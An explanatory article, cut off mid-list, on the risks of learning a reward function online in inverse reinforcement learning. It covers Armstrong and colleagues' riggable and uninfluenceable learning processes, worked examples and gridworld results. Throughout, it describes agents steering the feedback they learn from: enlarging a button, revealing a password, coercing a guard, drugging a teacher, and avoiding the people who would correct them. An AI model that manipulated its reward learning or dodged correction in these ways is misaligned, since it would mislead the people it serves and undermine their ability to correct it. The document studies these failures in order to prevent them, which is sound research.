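# Risks of learning the reward function online during deployment in inverse reinforcement learning

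## Background: inferring a reward function from human behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring what someone is trying to achieve from what they do. A program observes a person driving a car or walking through a maze, assumes that the person is pursuing some goal reasonably well, and looks for a numerical description of that goal, called a reward function, that would explain the behaviour. A machine can then pursue the same goal. The methods appeal to designers because goals are hard to write down precisely enough for a machine to optimise.

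In the simplest form of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the machine finishes learning the reward function before it starts to act. A machine that works alongside people for a long time would do better to keep learning. But using IRL during deployment is risky because the machine's actions can change the behaviour it learns from, and some of those changes may raise its score without benefiting the person.

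### Rewards, policies and beliefs

In ordinary reinforcement learning, which IRL reverses, the designer writes a reward function and an algorithm searches for a policy. An agent takes actions in an environment, which returns observations with certain probabilities. The agent's policy determines its next action, or the probability of each possible action, based on what has happened so far. The reward function assigns a number to what happens, and an optimal policy is one that earns the highest total reward on average.

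Writing the reward function is often the hard part. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) compare it to devising the scoring for a game. Designers usually begin with a proxy, a simple reward function that seems to encourage the behaviour they want, and test an agent on it. The agent may find an easy, unintended behaviour that scores well. The designers then add a requirement to rule it out, and the process repeats.

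Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the inverse problem of finding a reward function from behaviour that is assumed to be optimal. They used a Markov decision process, a model in which what happens next depends only on the current state and the chosen action. They suggested that a machine could acquire a skill by working out what a skilled performer is aiming at, and that a scientist could find out what reward function a natural system is optimising. Two of their three algorithms require the demonstrator's whole policy as input. The third is closer to practice and uses a finite set of trajectories, which are records of the states the demonstrator passed through and the actions taken.

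The usual reason for recovering a reward function, rather than simply copying the behaviour, is that a reward function transfers better to new environments. For example, a preference for reaching the exit quickly still applies in a new maze, where a route copied from the old one would be useless. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) list transfer to new environments among the main things people hope to do with a learned reward, along with improving on the demonstrator's performance.

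### The Boltzmann-rational human

Ng and Russell assumed a demonstrator who acts optimally. Real people take wrong turnings and press wrong buttons, and an algorithm that treats every slip as a considered choice will draw absurd conclusions. The common way to allow for slips is the Boltzmann-rational model, which makes better actions more probable without making them certain:

P(action | reward function) = exp(β × value of the action) / [sum of exp(β × value) over all available actions]

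Here, the value of an action is the total reward the person can expect after taking it if they act optimally from then on. This value depends on the reward function, so different reward functions predict different behaviour. The parameter β (beta) is zero or positive, and in *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (2019) it stands for the confidence that the demonstrator is acting optimally. At β = 0, the person chooses at random, so the choices carry no information. When β is large, the person almost always picks the best action. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adopts this model as the standard one and also assumes that the choices are independent of one another given the action values, so the probability of a whole demonstration is the product of the probabilities of its steps.

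To infer a reward function from actions, an observer also needs a prior, which is the probability of each candidate reward function before the new evidence. Using Bayes' theorem, the observer multiplies each candidate's prior by the probability of the observed behaviour under that candidate, then rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives the posterior.

An essay on Arbital, a wiki with many pages on AI alignment, describes a robot that has to deliver an item from a store but is unsure whether the user wants it at home or at the office. Based on its observations so far, the robot assigns a 60% probability to home and 40% to the office. A delivery is worth 1 in the right place and 0 in the wrong one.

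Suppose now that the user has an app with two buttons, "home" and "office", that pressing the right one has value 1 and the wrong one value 0, and that β is 2. The user presses "office". The calculation runs as follows:

- If the user wants the office, the probability of this press is e² / (e² + e⁰) = 7.39 / 8.39, or about 0.88.
- If the user wants home, the probability of the same press is 1 / 8.39, or about 0.12.
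- The posterior probability of the office is (0.4 × 0.88) / (0.4 × 0.88 + 0.6 × 0.12) = 0.352 / 0.424, or about 0.83.

One press has raised the probability of the office from 40% to 83%, so the robot should change its destination. A second, independent press of the same button would raise it to about 97%.

The result depends heavily on β. The first press would have raised the probability of the office to only 64% with β = 1, but to 99% with β = 5. A robot that assumes its user is careful when the user is careless will become confident in wrong conclusions.

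### Many reward functions fit the same behaviour

In general, infinitely many reward functions fit the same observed behaviour. For example, a reward function that is zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any behaviour. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy and suggested heuristics for choosing among the candidates, such as preferring a reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin.

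The Boltzmann model has ambiguities of its own. Adding 10 to the value of both buttons changes none of the probabilities above. Nor does doubling all the values while halving β, which means that a user with strong preferences and poor aim looks the same as one with mild preferences and good aim. (Some methods infer β and the reward function together, and they have to face this directly.)

Lazzati and Metelli call the set of reward functions that fit the available evidence the feasible set. New evidence can shrink this set but never enlarge it. They point out that most existing methods pick an arbitrary member of the set and optimise it as though it were the true reward function. This is often harmless as long as the robot stays in the conditions where the demonstrations took place. But suppose a user has always accepted deliveries at the office, and always on weekdays. "Deliver to the office"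 and "deliver to wherever the user is at noon" fit that record equally well, but they imply different destinations on the first Saturday. More weekday evidence would not show which is right. The robot needs evidence from the user on Saturday, when it has already been deployed.

### Learning first, or learning while acting

Designers can arrange the two jobs, learning the reward function and optimising it, in two ways.

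One approach is to learn the reward function first and optimise it afterwards. People supply demonstrations or judgements, an algorithm fits a reward function to them, the designers freeze the result, and a second algorithm optimises it. Armstrong and colleagues describe this as the typical practice. It has a safety advantage because the evidence is complete before the agent starts optimising, so nothing the agent does can alter it.

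The second is online reward learning, in which the agent learns the reward function while acting to maximise it. Armstrong and colleagues call this "one life" learning because the agent has a single continuous run, with no separate training phase before it. The agent acts, people respond, and the agent updates its estimate of the reward function and acts on the new estimate.

The main reason to keep learning the reward function during deployment is that people can correct it. A frozen reward function keeps its mistakes, and an optimiser tends to find them. Freezing causes further problems once the agent's behaviour drifts away from the data used to train the reward model. If people continue to give feedback, they can respond when they see the agent find an unintended way to score well, and their response changes the reward function that the agent is optimising. Repairs that designers would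 otherwise make by hand after each exploit become part of the system's normal operation. This matters most for exploits that nobody foresaw, because no demonstration collected beforehand would have addressed them.

The essay on Arbital gives another reason, which is that a useful assistant should ask when it is unsure and tell the user what it has and has not understood. An agent can learn from such exchanges only if it mixes learning with acting. If the delivery robot relies on its prior alone, it heads for the home and is right 60% of the time. If it first waits for the user to press a button, with β = 2 as before, it is right about 88% of the time, because either press settles which destination is more probable. A robot that had stopped learning before it set out could not use the press, so it would be right only 60% of the time.

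So there are safety reasons for online learning as well as commercial ones. Anyone who proposes to avoid its risks by going back to strict stages has to explain how people will discover mistakes in the frozen reward function, and what will happen then.

### A current example: interactive IRL

Researchers are now building IRL methods for settings where the learner takes part in the scene it observes. In *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (May 2026), Mao, Liu and colleagues object that conventional IRL isolates the learner from the "expert", their word for the agent whose reward function the learner is inferring. In one of their motivating cases, a robot helps a person through a maze by opening doors that the person cannot open. The robot's choices determine which paths the person can take, and the robot has to infer the destination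 from the paths the person does take. In another, a vehicle meets a pedestrian at an intersection, and each has somewhere to go.

Earlier work on interactive IRL had mostly covered cases where the learner and the expert have either the same reward function or exactly opposite ones. Assistance games, which some researchers propose as a remedy for the problems of online learning, are an example of the first case. Mao and colleagues allow any relation between the two reward functions.

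Their algorithm has two nested loops. The learner interacts with the expert under its current policy and records the trajectories. The inner loop adjusts the estimate of the expert's reward function to make the recorded behaviour as probable as possible. The outer loop then adjusts the learner's side of the interaction to raise the learner's own reward. The two then interact again, so the next batch of data comes from an expert who is responding to a changed learner.

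In a simulated navigation task with a robot and a human, their method, which accounts for the mutual influence, gave the robot a cumulative reward of −21.09. This was close to the −20.22 of a benchmark method that had access to both true reward functions. A conventional IRL method, which learned from demonstrations generated with the learner's initial reward function, reached only −101.45.

Mao and colleagues do not mention manipulation in the main text of their paper. This is a little surprising, because one of their test environments is called "physical deception". In it, the learner controls two agents that know which of two landmarks is the target. The expert does not know, and the learner must get close to the target while keeping the expert away from it. They treat this as an ordinary objective in a game of partly opposed interests, which it is within their framework.

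The framework also avoids the worst problem, because the learner's own reward comes from outside and stays the same however much the learner influences the expert. Online reward learning in the full sense removes this protection, because the agent takes its goal from the person it is influencing. The outer loop's update in the algorithm contains a term for how the estimate of the expert's reward function shifts when the learner's own parameters shift. When the learner's reward is fixed, this term helps it plan around the expert. If the learner's score came from the inferred reward function, a term of the same kind would favour any change that made that function easier to satisfy.

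### Feedback as a target

According to Armstrong and colleagues, the general difficulty is that the human's feedback becomes an optimisation target when the agent learns its reward function and maximises it at the same time. Feedback is only evidence in the staged arrangement, but in the online arrangement it is also an event in the environment that affects the agent's score and that the agent's actions can make more or less likely.

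The Boltzmann formula treats a press of the "office" button as the result of the user's wishes and some noise, with no term for the robot's influence. Suppose the robot also controls the app's layout, and deliveries to the office are slow and often fail. A larger "home" button would bring in more presses for home. Each press would raise the posterior probability that the user wants delivery at home, and the robot would record a success on every delivery there, including deliveries to people who were waiting at work.

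Armstrong and colleagues note that an agent may exploit people's biases and inconsistencies by accident, simply because doing so leads to more reward. The agent doesn't need to understand deception to do this. They also describe a system that nominally asks a user for a secret password and is rewarded, indirectly, when the user enters it correctly. The system then has an incentive to tell the user the password.

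## A formal model of an agent that learns its reward function while acting

The system that gives away its own password, the robot with the oversized "home" button, and any assistant that asks a useful question all affect the evidence they learn from. Designers need a way to tell asking from steering that doesn't depend on how the behaviour looks from outside. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) used the title phrase for an agent's manipulation of the process that selects its values. Armstrong and colleagues (2020) give precise definitions that apply to any rule for turning experience into a reward function.

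### Histories, environments and learning processes

In this model, the agent acts and observes for a fixed number of turns. A history is the sequence of actions and observations so far, and a complete history covers every turn. The agent's policy is π, and the environment is μ (mu). The probability of each observation can depend on everything that has happened so far, so an environment can include people who remember how the agent treated them earlier.

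The agent doesn't know which environment it is in. It has a set of candidate environments and a prior over them, ξ (xi), which it updates as observations come in. Each candidate specifies how people would answer every question the agent could ask, including questions it never asks.

A reward function, R, assigns a number to each complete history. (Reinforcement learning researchers would usually call this number the return, meaning the total reward over the whole run.) Finally, a reward-learning process, ρ (rho), assigns probabilities to reward functions given a complete history:

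P(R | h, ρ)

In IRL, ρ would combine Bayes' theorem with a model of human behaviour, such as the Boltzmann formula, but the definition allows any rule. Armstrong and colleagues chose this definition because anything people would informally call a reward-learning process has to produce at least these probabilities.

In the running example, a child asks a parent for career advice. The child takes a single action, asking either the mother (M) or the father (F), and hears one of two answers, "banker" (B) or "doctor" (D). The four complete histories are therefore MB, MD, FB and FD. The child treats the answer as final, so with probability 1 its reward function is R_B, which rewards becoming a banker, after MB or FB, and R_D, which rewards becoming a doctor, after MD or FD.

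Banking is the easier career, so R_B equals 10 on every history and R_D equals 1. There are four possible environments, μ_BB, μ_BD, μ_DB and μ_DD, where the first letter is the answer the mother would give and the second is the answer the father would give.

### The value of a policy

The agent tries to maximise the reward it expects under whichever reward function it ends up with. At the start of the run, the value of a policy is

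V(π) = Σ_h P(h | π, ξ) × [Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) × R(h)]

where Σ_h means adding up over all complete histories and Σ_R means adding up over all reward functions. The term outside the brackets is the probability that the policy produces a given history. The term in brackets is that history's score, averaged over the reward functions that the learning process considers possible after the same history.

Inside the brackets, the history h determines both how much weight each reward function gets, through P(R | h, ρ), and the score under that function, through R(h). An agent can therefore raise V by doing well under a given reward function, or by producing a history that shifts weight to one that is easier to score well on. Both kinds of gain count equally in V. The child can only do the second, because the scores of 10 and 1 are fixed and the child's only decision is whom to ask.

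The bracketed term assigns a number to each complete history, so it is itself a reward function. From the outside, the agent therefore looks like an ordinary optimiser of one fixed reward function. Armstrong and colleagues point out that nobody could tell from this combined function whether the agent can influence the learning process that produced it, so they look for the fault in that process and not in the agent's behaviour.

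A causal graph can also represent the problem, with an arrow meaning that one variable directly affects another. The policy affects the actions, the actions and observations make up the history, and the history determines the probabilities of the reward functions. The learned reward function is therefore a causal descendant of the policy.

Armstrong and colleagues would prefer a graph in which the arrow to the reward function comes from the environment. The history still carries information about the reward function, just as a thermometer reading does about the weather, but no path leads from the agent's actions to the reward function.

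### Conservation of expected evidence

A learning process can have a prior, update it on observations, and still be open to steering. Armstrong shows this with a coin in *Learning and manipulating learning*, a forum post that introduced the 2020 paper. Someone flips a coin and leaves it on a rock. In an hour, an observer can visit the rock for a few minutes, and wants to know whether the coin will be showing heads an hour after that. The natural method is to start with a 50% probability of heads and then go by the side that was showing when the observer last looked.

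But a visitor to the rock can also turn the coin over. A visitor who sets it to heads will then see heads and become certain of heads, using the same prior and update rule as before. If the coin determines an agent's reward function, an agent that sets the coin is choosing its own reward function while appearing to learn it.

The coin-turner violates a principle called conservation of expected evidence. A person's degree of belief before seeing evidence should equal the average of the beliefs they might hold afterwards, weighted by how likely each one is. The essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* opens with the witch trials that the priest Friedrich Spee described in 1631, in which an accused woman's fear in prison was taken as proof of her guilt, and so was a lack of fear. If both outcomes would raise the probability of guilt, the judge should have held a higher probability from the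 start.

The delivery robot's calculation is consistent with the principle. The robot starts with a 40% probability for the office and, with β = 2 as before, assigns probability 0.424 to an "office" press, which would raise the office's probability to 83.1%, and 0.576 to a "home" press, which would lower it to 8.3%. The average is 0.424 × 0.831 + 0.576 × 0.083 = 0.40, the same as the starting probability.

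Suppose the robot enlarges the "home" button so that the user presses it 90% of the time whatever they want, but the robot keeps using the old formula. The average becomes 0.1 × 0.831 + 0.9 × 0.083, or about 0.16, so the change has cut the expected probability of the office from 40% to 16%. If the formula accounted for the new layout, each press would count for less and the average would return to 40%.

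A quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value is called a martingale, and *Generalized Learning and Conditional Expectation* (2022) counts martingale principles among the central ones in models of rational learning. To apply the idea to reward functions, Armstrong and colleagues define the expected reward function after a complete history:

e_ρ(h) = Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) × R

This is a mixture of reward functions, weighted by their probabilities. The mixture makes sense as a goal because probabilities and weights play the same role once there is nothing more to learn, as the companion post *Probabilities, weights, sums* explains. At that point, an agent that gives R₁ and R₂ a 50% chance each should act as though its reward function were 0.5R₁ + 0.5R₂.

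A learning process is unriggable for a prior ξ if, for every partial history h_m, the average

Σ_h P(h | h_m, π, ξ) × e_ρ(h)

is the same for every policy π. Otherwise the process is riggable. With an unriggable process, an agent partway through its run has a definite expected reward function, and the next observation leaves it unchanged on average, whatever the agent does. With a riggable process, the expected reward function depends on what the agent is planning to do next.

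Unriggability constrains only the average of the reward functions the agent might learn. An agent that looks at the coin without touching it becomes certain of one reward function or the other, and an agent that stays away remains at 50-50. The expected reward function is the same in both cases, so the agent can choose how much it learns but cannot bias the learning toward either reward function.

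### Uninfluenceable processes

A process can satisfy this condition by coincidence, so Armstrong and colleagues define a stronger property. A process is uninfluenceable for a prior ξ if there is some rule η (eta) that assigns probabilities to reward functions given the environment, such that for every reward function and every complete history

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) × P(μ | h, ξ)

On the right-hand side, the agent uses the history to judge which environment it is in, and η maps environments to reward functions, so the history matters only as evidence about the environment. Armstrong's earlier post *Uninfluenceable learning agents* started from the same idea, that uncertainty about the correct reward function should come only from uncertainty about the initial state of the world.

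Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. To see why, average both sides of the equation over the histories that a policy might produce. The terms P(R | η, μ) don't involve the history, so they stay as they are. The terms P(μ | h, ξ) are beliefs about which environment the agent is in, and by conservation of expected evidence their average is the agent's present belief, P(μ | h_m, ξ). The expected probability of a reward function is therefore

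Σ_μ P(μ | h_m, ξ) × P(R | η, μ)

and the policy π has disappeared from it. The argument requires the agent to use the same prior to predict histories and to learn from them. The robot with the enlarged button broke this condition, because its formula assumed a user whom the layout did not affect.

### One process, three priors

The same learning process can be riggable or not depending on the prior. In the following cases, the child's rule stays the same and only the child's beliefs about the parents change.

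| The child's prior | Expected reward function, asking the mother | Expected reward function, asking the father | Value of asking mother / father | Property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| μ_BB and μ_DD, 1/2 each | ½R_B + ½R_D | ½R_B + ½R_D | 5.5 / 5.5 | Uninfluenceable |
| All four environments, 1/4 each | ½R_B + ½R_D | ½R_B + ½R_D | 5.5 / 5.5 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| μ_BD for certain | R_B | R_D | 10 / 1 | Riggable |

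When the parents always agree, the rule η assigns R_B to μ_BB and R_D to μ_DD. The right career is already fixed before the agent asks, and asking either parent reveals it.

When all four answer pairs are equally likely, the expected reward function is still the same whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable. But Armstrong and colleagues show by contradiction that no rule η can produce this process.

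1. After the history MB, the environments μ_BB and μ_BD are equally likely, and the child is certain of R_B. So the average of P(R_B | η, μ_BB) and P(R_B | η, μ_BD) must be 1. Neither can be larger than 1, so both are exactly 1, and η assigns R_B to μ_BD.
2. After the history FD, the environments μ_DD and μ_BD are equally likely, and the child is certain of R_D. By the same reasoning, η assigns R_D to μ_BD.
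3. The rule can't give both R_B and R_D a probability of 1 in the same environment, so it doesn't exist.

The problem arises only in the worlds where the parents disagree. In μ_BD, there is no fact about the right career until the child's choice of parent settles it. The child could exploit this if it knew which parent favours banking, but it doesn't. In a comment on Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), Ryan Carey suggests that uninfluenceability resembles a medical treatment that has no effect on any individual patient, while unriggability resembles one that has no effect on average. Switching from the mother to the father changes the career in half of the worlds, but the changes go in opposite directions and cancel out.

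In the riggable case, the child knows before asking that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", so neither answer gives it new information. It still has to ask one of them, because its learning rule uses only answers it has heard, not answers it can predict. The child therefore chooses its career by choosing which parent to ask.

Asking the mother yields "banker" with probability P(μ_BB) + P(μ_BD), and asking the father yields it with probability P(μ_BB) + P(μ_DB). The process is unriggable exactly when P(μ_BD) = P(μ_DB), and uninfluenceable only when both are zero. In *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* (2021), Armstrong argues that this kind of equality is fragile. Suppose the child finds the mother's diary and concludes that she is 80% likely to say "banker", while the father remains at 50%. Asking the mother is now worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2, against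 5.5 for asking the father, so the child has a reason to pick her. Strictly speaking, a process in which the child could find such a diary was never unriggable, because the definition covers every partial history the agent might reach.

### The partial converse

Armstrong and colleagues also prove a result in the other direction, their Theorem 4. For any unriggable process, there is a replacement process, with its own prior and possibly a larger set of environments, for which the following hold:

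- The new prior predicts the same observations with the same probabilities after every history and action.
- The expected reward function after each complete history is unchanged.
- The replacement process is uninfluenceable.

A policy's value depends on the learning process only through the expected reward function, so the two agents have the same optimal behaviour.

The 2021 post illustrates the replacement informally with a ghost that has a fixed opinion about the child's career. The ghost possesses whichever parent the child asks and answers in their place. There are two environments, one for each opinion, and the child can't change the ghost's mind. The child still hears "banker" half the time, as it did when all four answer pairs were equally likely. The ghost has the same effect as a pair of parents who always agree. A child who asks one parent once can't find out whether its learning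 process is uninfluenceable or merely unriggable, because the difference is in what the other parent would have said. With a diary, the child could tell the two cases apart, since the ghost's diary would change the expected answer of both parents equally.

The proof in the paper uses a different construction, which in this example keeps the four original environments and changes the reward functions attached to them. The starting point is the child's expected reward function before asking anyone, ½R_B + ½R_D. Hearing "banker" from either parent would shift this by ½R_B − ½R_D, and hearing "doctor" would shift it by the opposite amount. For each environment, the construction adds the shifts from both parents, including the parent whom the child never asks:

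- μ_BB receives 3/2 R_B − 1/2 R_D.
- μ_BD and μ_DB receive ½R_B + ½R_D, because the two shifts cancel.
- μ_DD receives 3/2 R_D − 1/2 R_B.

The history MB is a good test. It leaves μ_BB and μ_BD equally likely, so the expected reward function is

½ × (3/2 R_B − 1/2 R_D) + ½ × (1/2 R_B + 1/2 R_D) = R_B

which is what the child's original rule gives. In numbers, the two environments are worth 14.5 and 5.5, and their average is 10.

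The function 3/2 R_B − 1/2 R_D counts success in banking one and a half times and success in medicine as a loss, which neither parent ever recommended. The coefficients 3/2 and −1/2 are legitimate as weights on reward functions, though they would be meaningless as probabilities. The child never acts on this function alone, because every answer leaves two environments possible and the unusual weights average out across them. Assigning 2R_B to μ_BB, 2R_D to μ_DD and zero to the other two environments works equally well, so the construction is not unique.

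If the child learns more about the parents' answers, the replacement has to be stranger. Armstrong and colleagues consider a version in which the parents write their answers down in advance, the child decides whose answer to follow, and the child then sees both. A child who sees that the mother wrote "banker" and the father wrote "doctor" knows that it is in μ_BD. Its reward function is R_B if it chose the mother and R_D if it chose the father, so no single reward function for μ_BD can match both.

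The theorem still holds, but only if we add twelve impossible environments in which the child's choice changes what the parents have already written. Each of the sixteen environments has probability 1/16, and the impossible effects cancel out in the predictions. The history in which the child follows the father and both parents wrote "banker" is then compatible with four environments. Two of them have the reward function 3/2 R_B − 1/2 R_D and two have 1/2 R_B + 1/2 R_D, which again average to R_B.

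The theorem establishes an equivalence between expected reward functions, but it doesn't show that an unriggable process was tracking a real fact. Since the two agents share their optimal behaviour, anything unwelcome that an unriggable agent does is also optimal for some uninfluenceable agent. Being uninfluenceable therefore protects people only if η, the rule that translates facts into reward functions, is sensible.

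### When a "learning process" is not learning

The definitions sometimes disagree with intuition about what counts as learning. In his other example from *Learning and manipulating learning*, Armstrong borrows the two guards of the old riddle, one of whom tells the truth while the other lies. An AI has to find out from them whether humans prefer cake or death, and it could go about this in several ways:

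- The AI immediately asks one guard at random and takes the answer as the truth.
- The AI investigates until it is sure which guard is truthful, asks that guard, and takes the answer as the truth.
- The AI ignores the guards, writes "cake" or "death" on the ground, whichever is easier to maximise, and takes the writing as the truth.

Writing on the ground works the same way as the coin trick. Surprisingly, asking a random guard is a proper learning process, while the careful investigation is not.

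Suppose the investigating AI considers itself sure once it reaches 99% confidence. It is already 98% confident that the red guard is truthful, and it expects this guard to say "cake", but it would find death much easier to maximise. A little more evidence would commit it to maximising cake, which it can avoid by walking away before it reaches 99%. A more powerful AI could take control of the guard and force the answer "death". It would have plenty of time to do this, because its reward function isn't fixed until it reaches 99%.

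An AI that asks a randomly chosen guard cannot steer the answer. If the guard says "cake", either the guard is truthful and humans prefer cake, or the guard is a liar and humans prefer death. The AI has ruled out the other two combinations, so it has learned something about the world, although not what its designers hoped it would learn. If the AI could choose which guard to ask, it would be like a child with disagreeing parents. Because the guards always disagree, any clue about who was lying would let it choose the answer as well.

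Armstrong argues more broadly that observable facts don't establish what people prefer, so a designer has to supply a rule, ρ, connecting the two. Most ways of writing this rule have problems, and calling it a learning process doesn't fix them. He considered reserving the word "learning" for unriggable processes, but decided against it because people generally regard "ask your programmer" as learning, and that process is riggable.

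One commenter on the post objects that the name "uninfluenceable" suggests more safety than the definition provides. Suppose a reward function measures how much the human teacher smiles, and the learning process assigns it probability 1 after every history. No action can change which reward function the agent ends up with, so the process is uninfluenceable, but the agent has a strong incentive to drug the teacher into smiling. The objection is correct, though it applies more to the name than to the mathematics. A reward function based on smiles would be just as dangerous if a programmer had written it by hand. The definitions cover how an agent arrives at its reward function and don't restrict what it does to people to get a high score.

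Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a learning process that humans can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. To make the process unriggable, designers have to settle many details in advance, including what counts as "asking" and what counts as a "parent". This is an awkward limitation for online learning, because its main purpose is to let people correct unforeseen mistakes.

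## What goes wrong when actions affect the learned reward

An agent that can influence which reward function it learns will tend to steer itself towards one that is easy to satisfy. Armstrong and colleagues show that it may even do things that are bad according to every reward function it is considering. It may ask a question whose answer it can already predict, or avoid asking because it can predict the answer. Some forms of manipulation remain possible even when the learning process is unriggable.

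### Sacrificing reward with certainty

In the riggable version of the career example, the child is certain that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor". Armstrong and colleagues add a penalty of 1 for asking the mother, which applies under both reward functions. The scores are then as follows:

| The child's choice | Score under R_B | Score under R_D | Reward function learned | Score the child receives |
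|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | R_B | 9 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | R_D | 1 |

Asking the father is better by 1 under both R_B and R_D, so asking the mother is a mistake whichever career is right. The child asks her anyway, because it expects 9 from asking her and 1 from asking him. These numbers come from different columns of the table, whereas an agent with a fixed reward function would only compare numbers in the same column. The child would accept any penalty below 9 to avoid hearing "doctor".

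Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. A policy does this when, from a given history onwards, some alternative policy's worst possible outcome is better than the policy's best one under every reward function that the learning process could assign. Neither bad luck nor uncertainty about which goal is right can therefore explain the loss.

If we hold the reward function fixed, at either R_B or R_D, asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 and brings no benefit. The child gains from asking only because it changes the reward function.

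### Why unriggable processes avoid the sacrifice

Armstrong and colleagues prove, as their Proposition 6, that an optimal policy for an unriggable process never sacrifices reward with certainty. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose the optimal policy does sacrifice reward with certainty to some alternative. For each reward function, there is then a dividing number that the alternative always exceeds and the optimal policy never reaches. In the table above, 9.5 would do for R_B and 0.5 for R_D.
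2. Dividing numbers average in the same way as reward functions. The mixture ½R_B + ½R_D has a dividing number of ½ × 9.5 + ½ × 0.5 = 5.
3. If the process is unriggable, both policies lead to the same expected reward function, and so to the same average dividing number.
4. The alternative scores above that number on average and the optimal policy scores below it. The optimal policy therefore isn't optimal, which is a contradiction.

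The child's case shows why step 3 matters. If all four combinations of answers are equally likely, the process is unriggable and both choices have the same dividing number, 5. Asking the mother earns 4.5 on average and asking the father earns 5.5, so the child asks the father and avoids the penalty. If the child is certain what each parent will say, the dividing numbers differ: 9.5 for the mother and 0.5 for the father. Asking the mother earns 9, which is below her dividing number, and asking the father earns 1, which is above his, but the child still asks the mother because 9 is more than 1.

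Armstrong and colleagues call Proposition 6 only a mildly positive result. It rules out policies that are certain to be worse under every reward function, but it still allows policies that are terrible under the correct one.

### Relabelling the reward functions

A riggable process doesn't always lead to a sacrifice. Without the penalty, the child loses nothing by asking the mother, because each reward function has the same value whichever parent the child asks.

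By Theorem 7, a learning process is riggable if and only if some relabelling of its reward functions would make the optimal policy sacrifice reward with certainty.

Relabelling means replacing each reward function with another while leaving the rest of the learning process alone. The child still asks the same parents and hears the same answers with the same probabilities. The answers "banker" and "doctor" still select two separate functions, but each function now assigns different numbers to what happens. The replacement must also be affine, which means that it preserves mixtures. If R_B becomes X and R_D becomes Y, then ½R_B + ½R_D must become ½X + ½Y.

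The proof of the theorem contains a recipe for finding such a relabelling. For the child without a penalty, it gives these numbers:

| The child's choice | Replacement for R_B | Replacement for R_D | Score the child receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Ask the father | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Asking the father scores 1 more than asking the mother in both columns. The child still asks the mother, because a child who asks her learns the replacement for R_B and scores 1, whereas one who asks the father learns the replacement for R_D and scores 0.

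In general, the recipe finds the latest point in a run at which two actions lead to different expected reward functions. It then chooses replacement reward functions that all make one of these actions worse by exactly 1, but also make that action lead to a reward function that gives higher rewards.

The converse of the theorem also holds. Relabelling preserves mixtures, so an unriggable process stays unriggable, and by Proposition 6 no relabelling of it can produce a sacrifice.

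If a riggable process happens to behave well, it does so only because of its particular reward functions, and a designer who adds or changes one loses the guarantee. The theorem establishes only that a bad set of reward functions exists, not that a sacrifice is likely, and the recipe's numbers are contrived. The mother's penalty is more persuasive evidence of likelihood because it is so ordinary. Steering people usually takes time or resources, and most sensible reward functions penalize using them. An agent that steers people anyway does something that every one of those functions penalizes.

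### A gridworld with two parents

Armstrong and colleagues also built the career example as a gridworld, a simulated board four squares wide and three high on which an agent moves one square per turn. The agent starts in the middle row, on the second square from the left, with the father one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east. A pile of money is just north of the start, and a stethoscope is just south of it. An episode ends when the agent reaches the money or the stethoscope, when it walks into a wall, or after ten steps.

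R_B gives 10 for reaching the money, and R_D gives 1 for reaching the stethoscope. Both deduct 0.1 per turn. The agent asks a parent by entering that parent's square, and the first answer determines its reward function. If it asks neither parent, its reward function stays an even mixture of R_B and R_D.

The agents learned by Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the total reward to expect from each action in each state and corrects the estimates by trial and error. There were 36 states, each combining one of the twelve squares with one of three conditions (R_B for certain, R_D for certain, or the even mixture). The exploration rate was 0.1, so the agents sometimes tried a random move instead of the one with the highest estimated reward. Armstrong and colleagues ran the algorithm 1,000 times for each set-up and averaged the results.

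They treated the mother's answer as correct. For comparison, they trained a second agent whose reward function is whatever the mother would say, whether or not the agent asks her. Each agent has a nominal score, computed with the reward function it ends up with, and a true score, computed with the mother's answer.

The standard agent can waste turns asking a pointless question. In one set-up, the mother always says "banker" and the father always says "doctor". The comparison agent goes straight north to the money and scores 10 − 0.1 = 9.9. The standard agent goes to the mother's square and back before going north, which takes five turns, so it scores 10 − 0.5 = 9.5.

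The standard agent makes the detour because its learning rule only counts answers it has received. If it went straight north to the money, it would still have the even mixture of R_B and R_D and would score only 4.9. Asking the father and fetching the stethoscope would score 0.7. The detour is another sacrifice with certainty, since going straight north scores higher under both R_B (9.9 against 9.5) and R_D (−0.1 against −0.5).

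The agent loses only 0.4 and ends up with the correct reward function, but it visits the mother because she says "banker", regardless of whether she is right. If the experimenters had treated the father's answer as correct, the same route would have had a true score of −0.5, when 0.9 was available.

In another set-up, both parents always say "doctor". The comparison agent goes south, collects the stethoscope and scores 0.9. The standard agent goes north to the money without asking either parent. With the even mixture, its nominal score is ½ × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9, while asking the father first would score 0.7. The money is worth nothing to a doctor, so the standard agent's true score is −0.1.

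This process is riggable even though both parents are certain to say "doctor". The agent can now ask neither parent, which leaves the probability of R_B at one half. By not asking, the agent keeps an uncertainty that the facts don't justify and benefits from it.

This is the most worrying of the gridworld results. The agent's nominal score is more than five times the comparison agent's, so a designer who compared these scores would choose the wrong agent. The result also undermines the main reason for learning online. If "doctor" stands for a correction people would like to make, the agent has learned to avoid the people who would make it.

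In the third set-up, all four combinations of answers are equally likely, which makes the process unriggable but influenceable. The standard agent asks the father because he is closer. The round trip and the final step take three turns, so the agent scores 9.7 if he says "banker" and 0.7 if he says "doctor", for a nominal average of 5.2. The comparison agent needs five turns to ask the mother and averages 5.0.

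The father's answer is the wrong one in half of the cases. The standard agent's true score in the four combinations is:

- 9.7 if both parents say "banker";
- 0.7 if both say "doctor";
- −0.3 if the father says "banker" and the mother "doctor", because the agent takes the money and R_D is correct;
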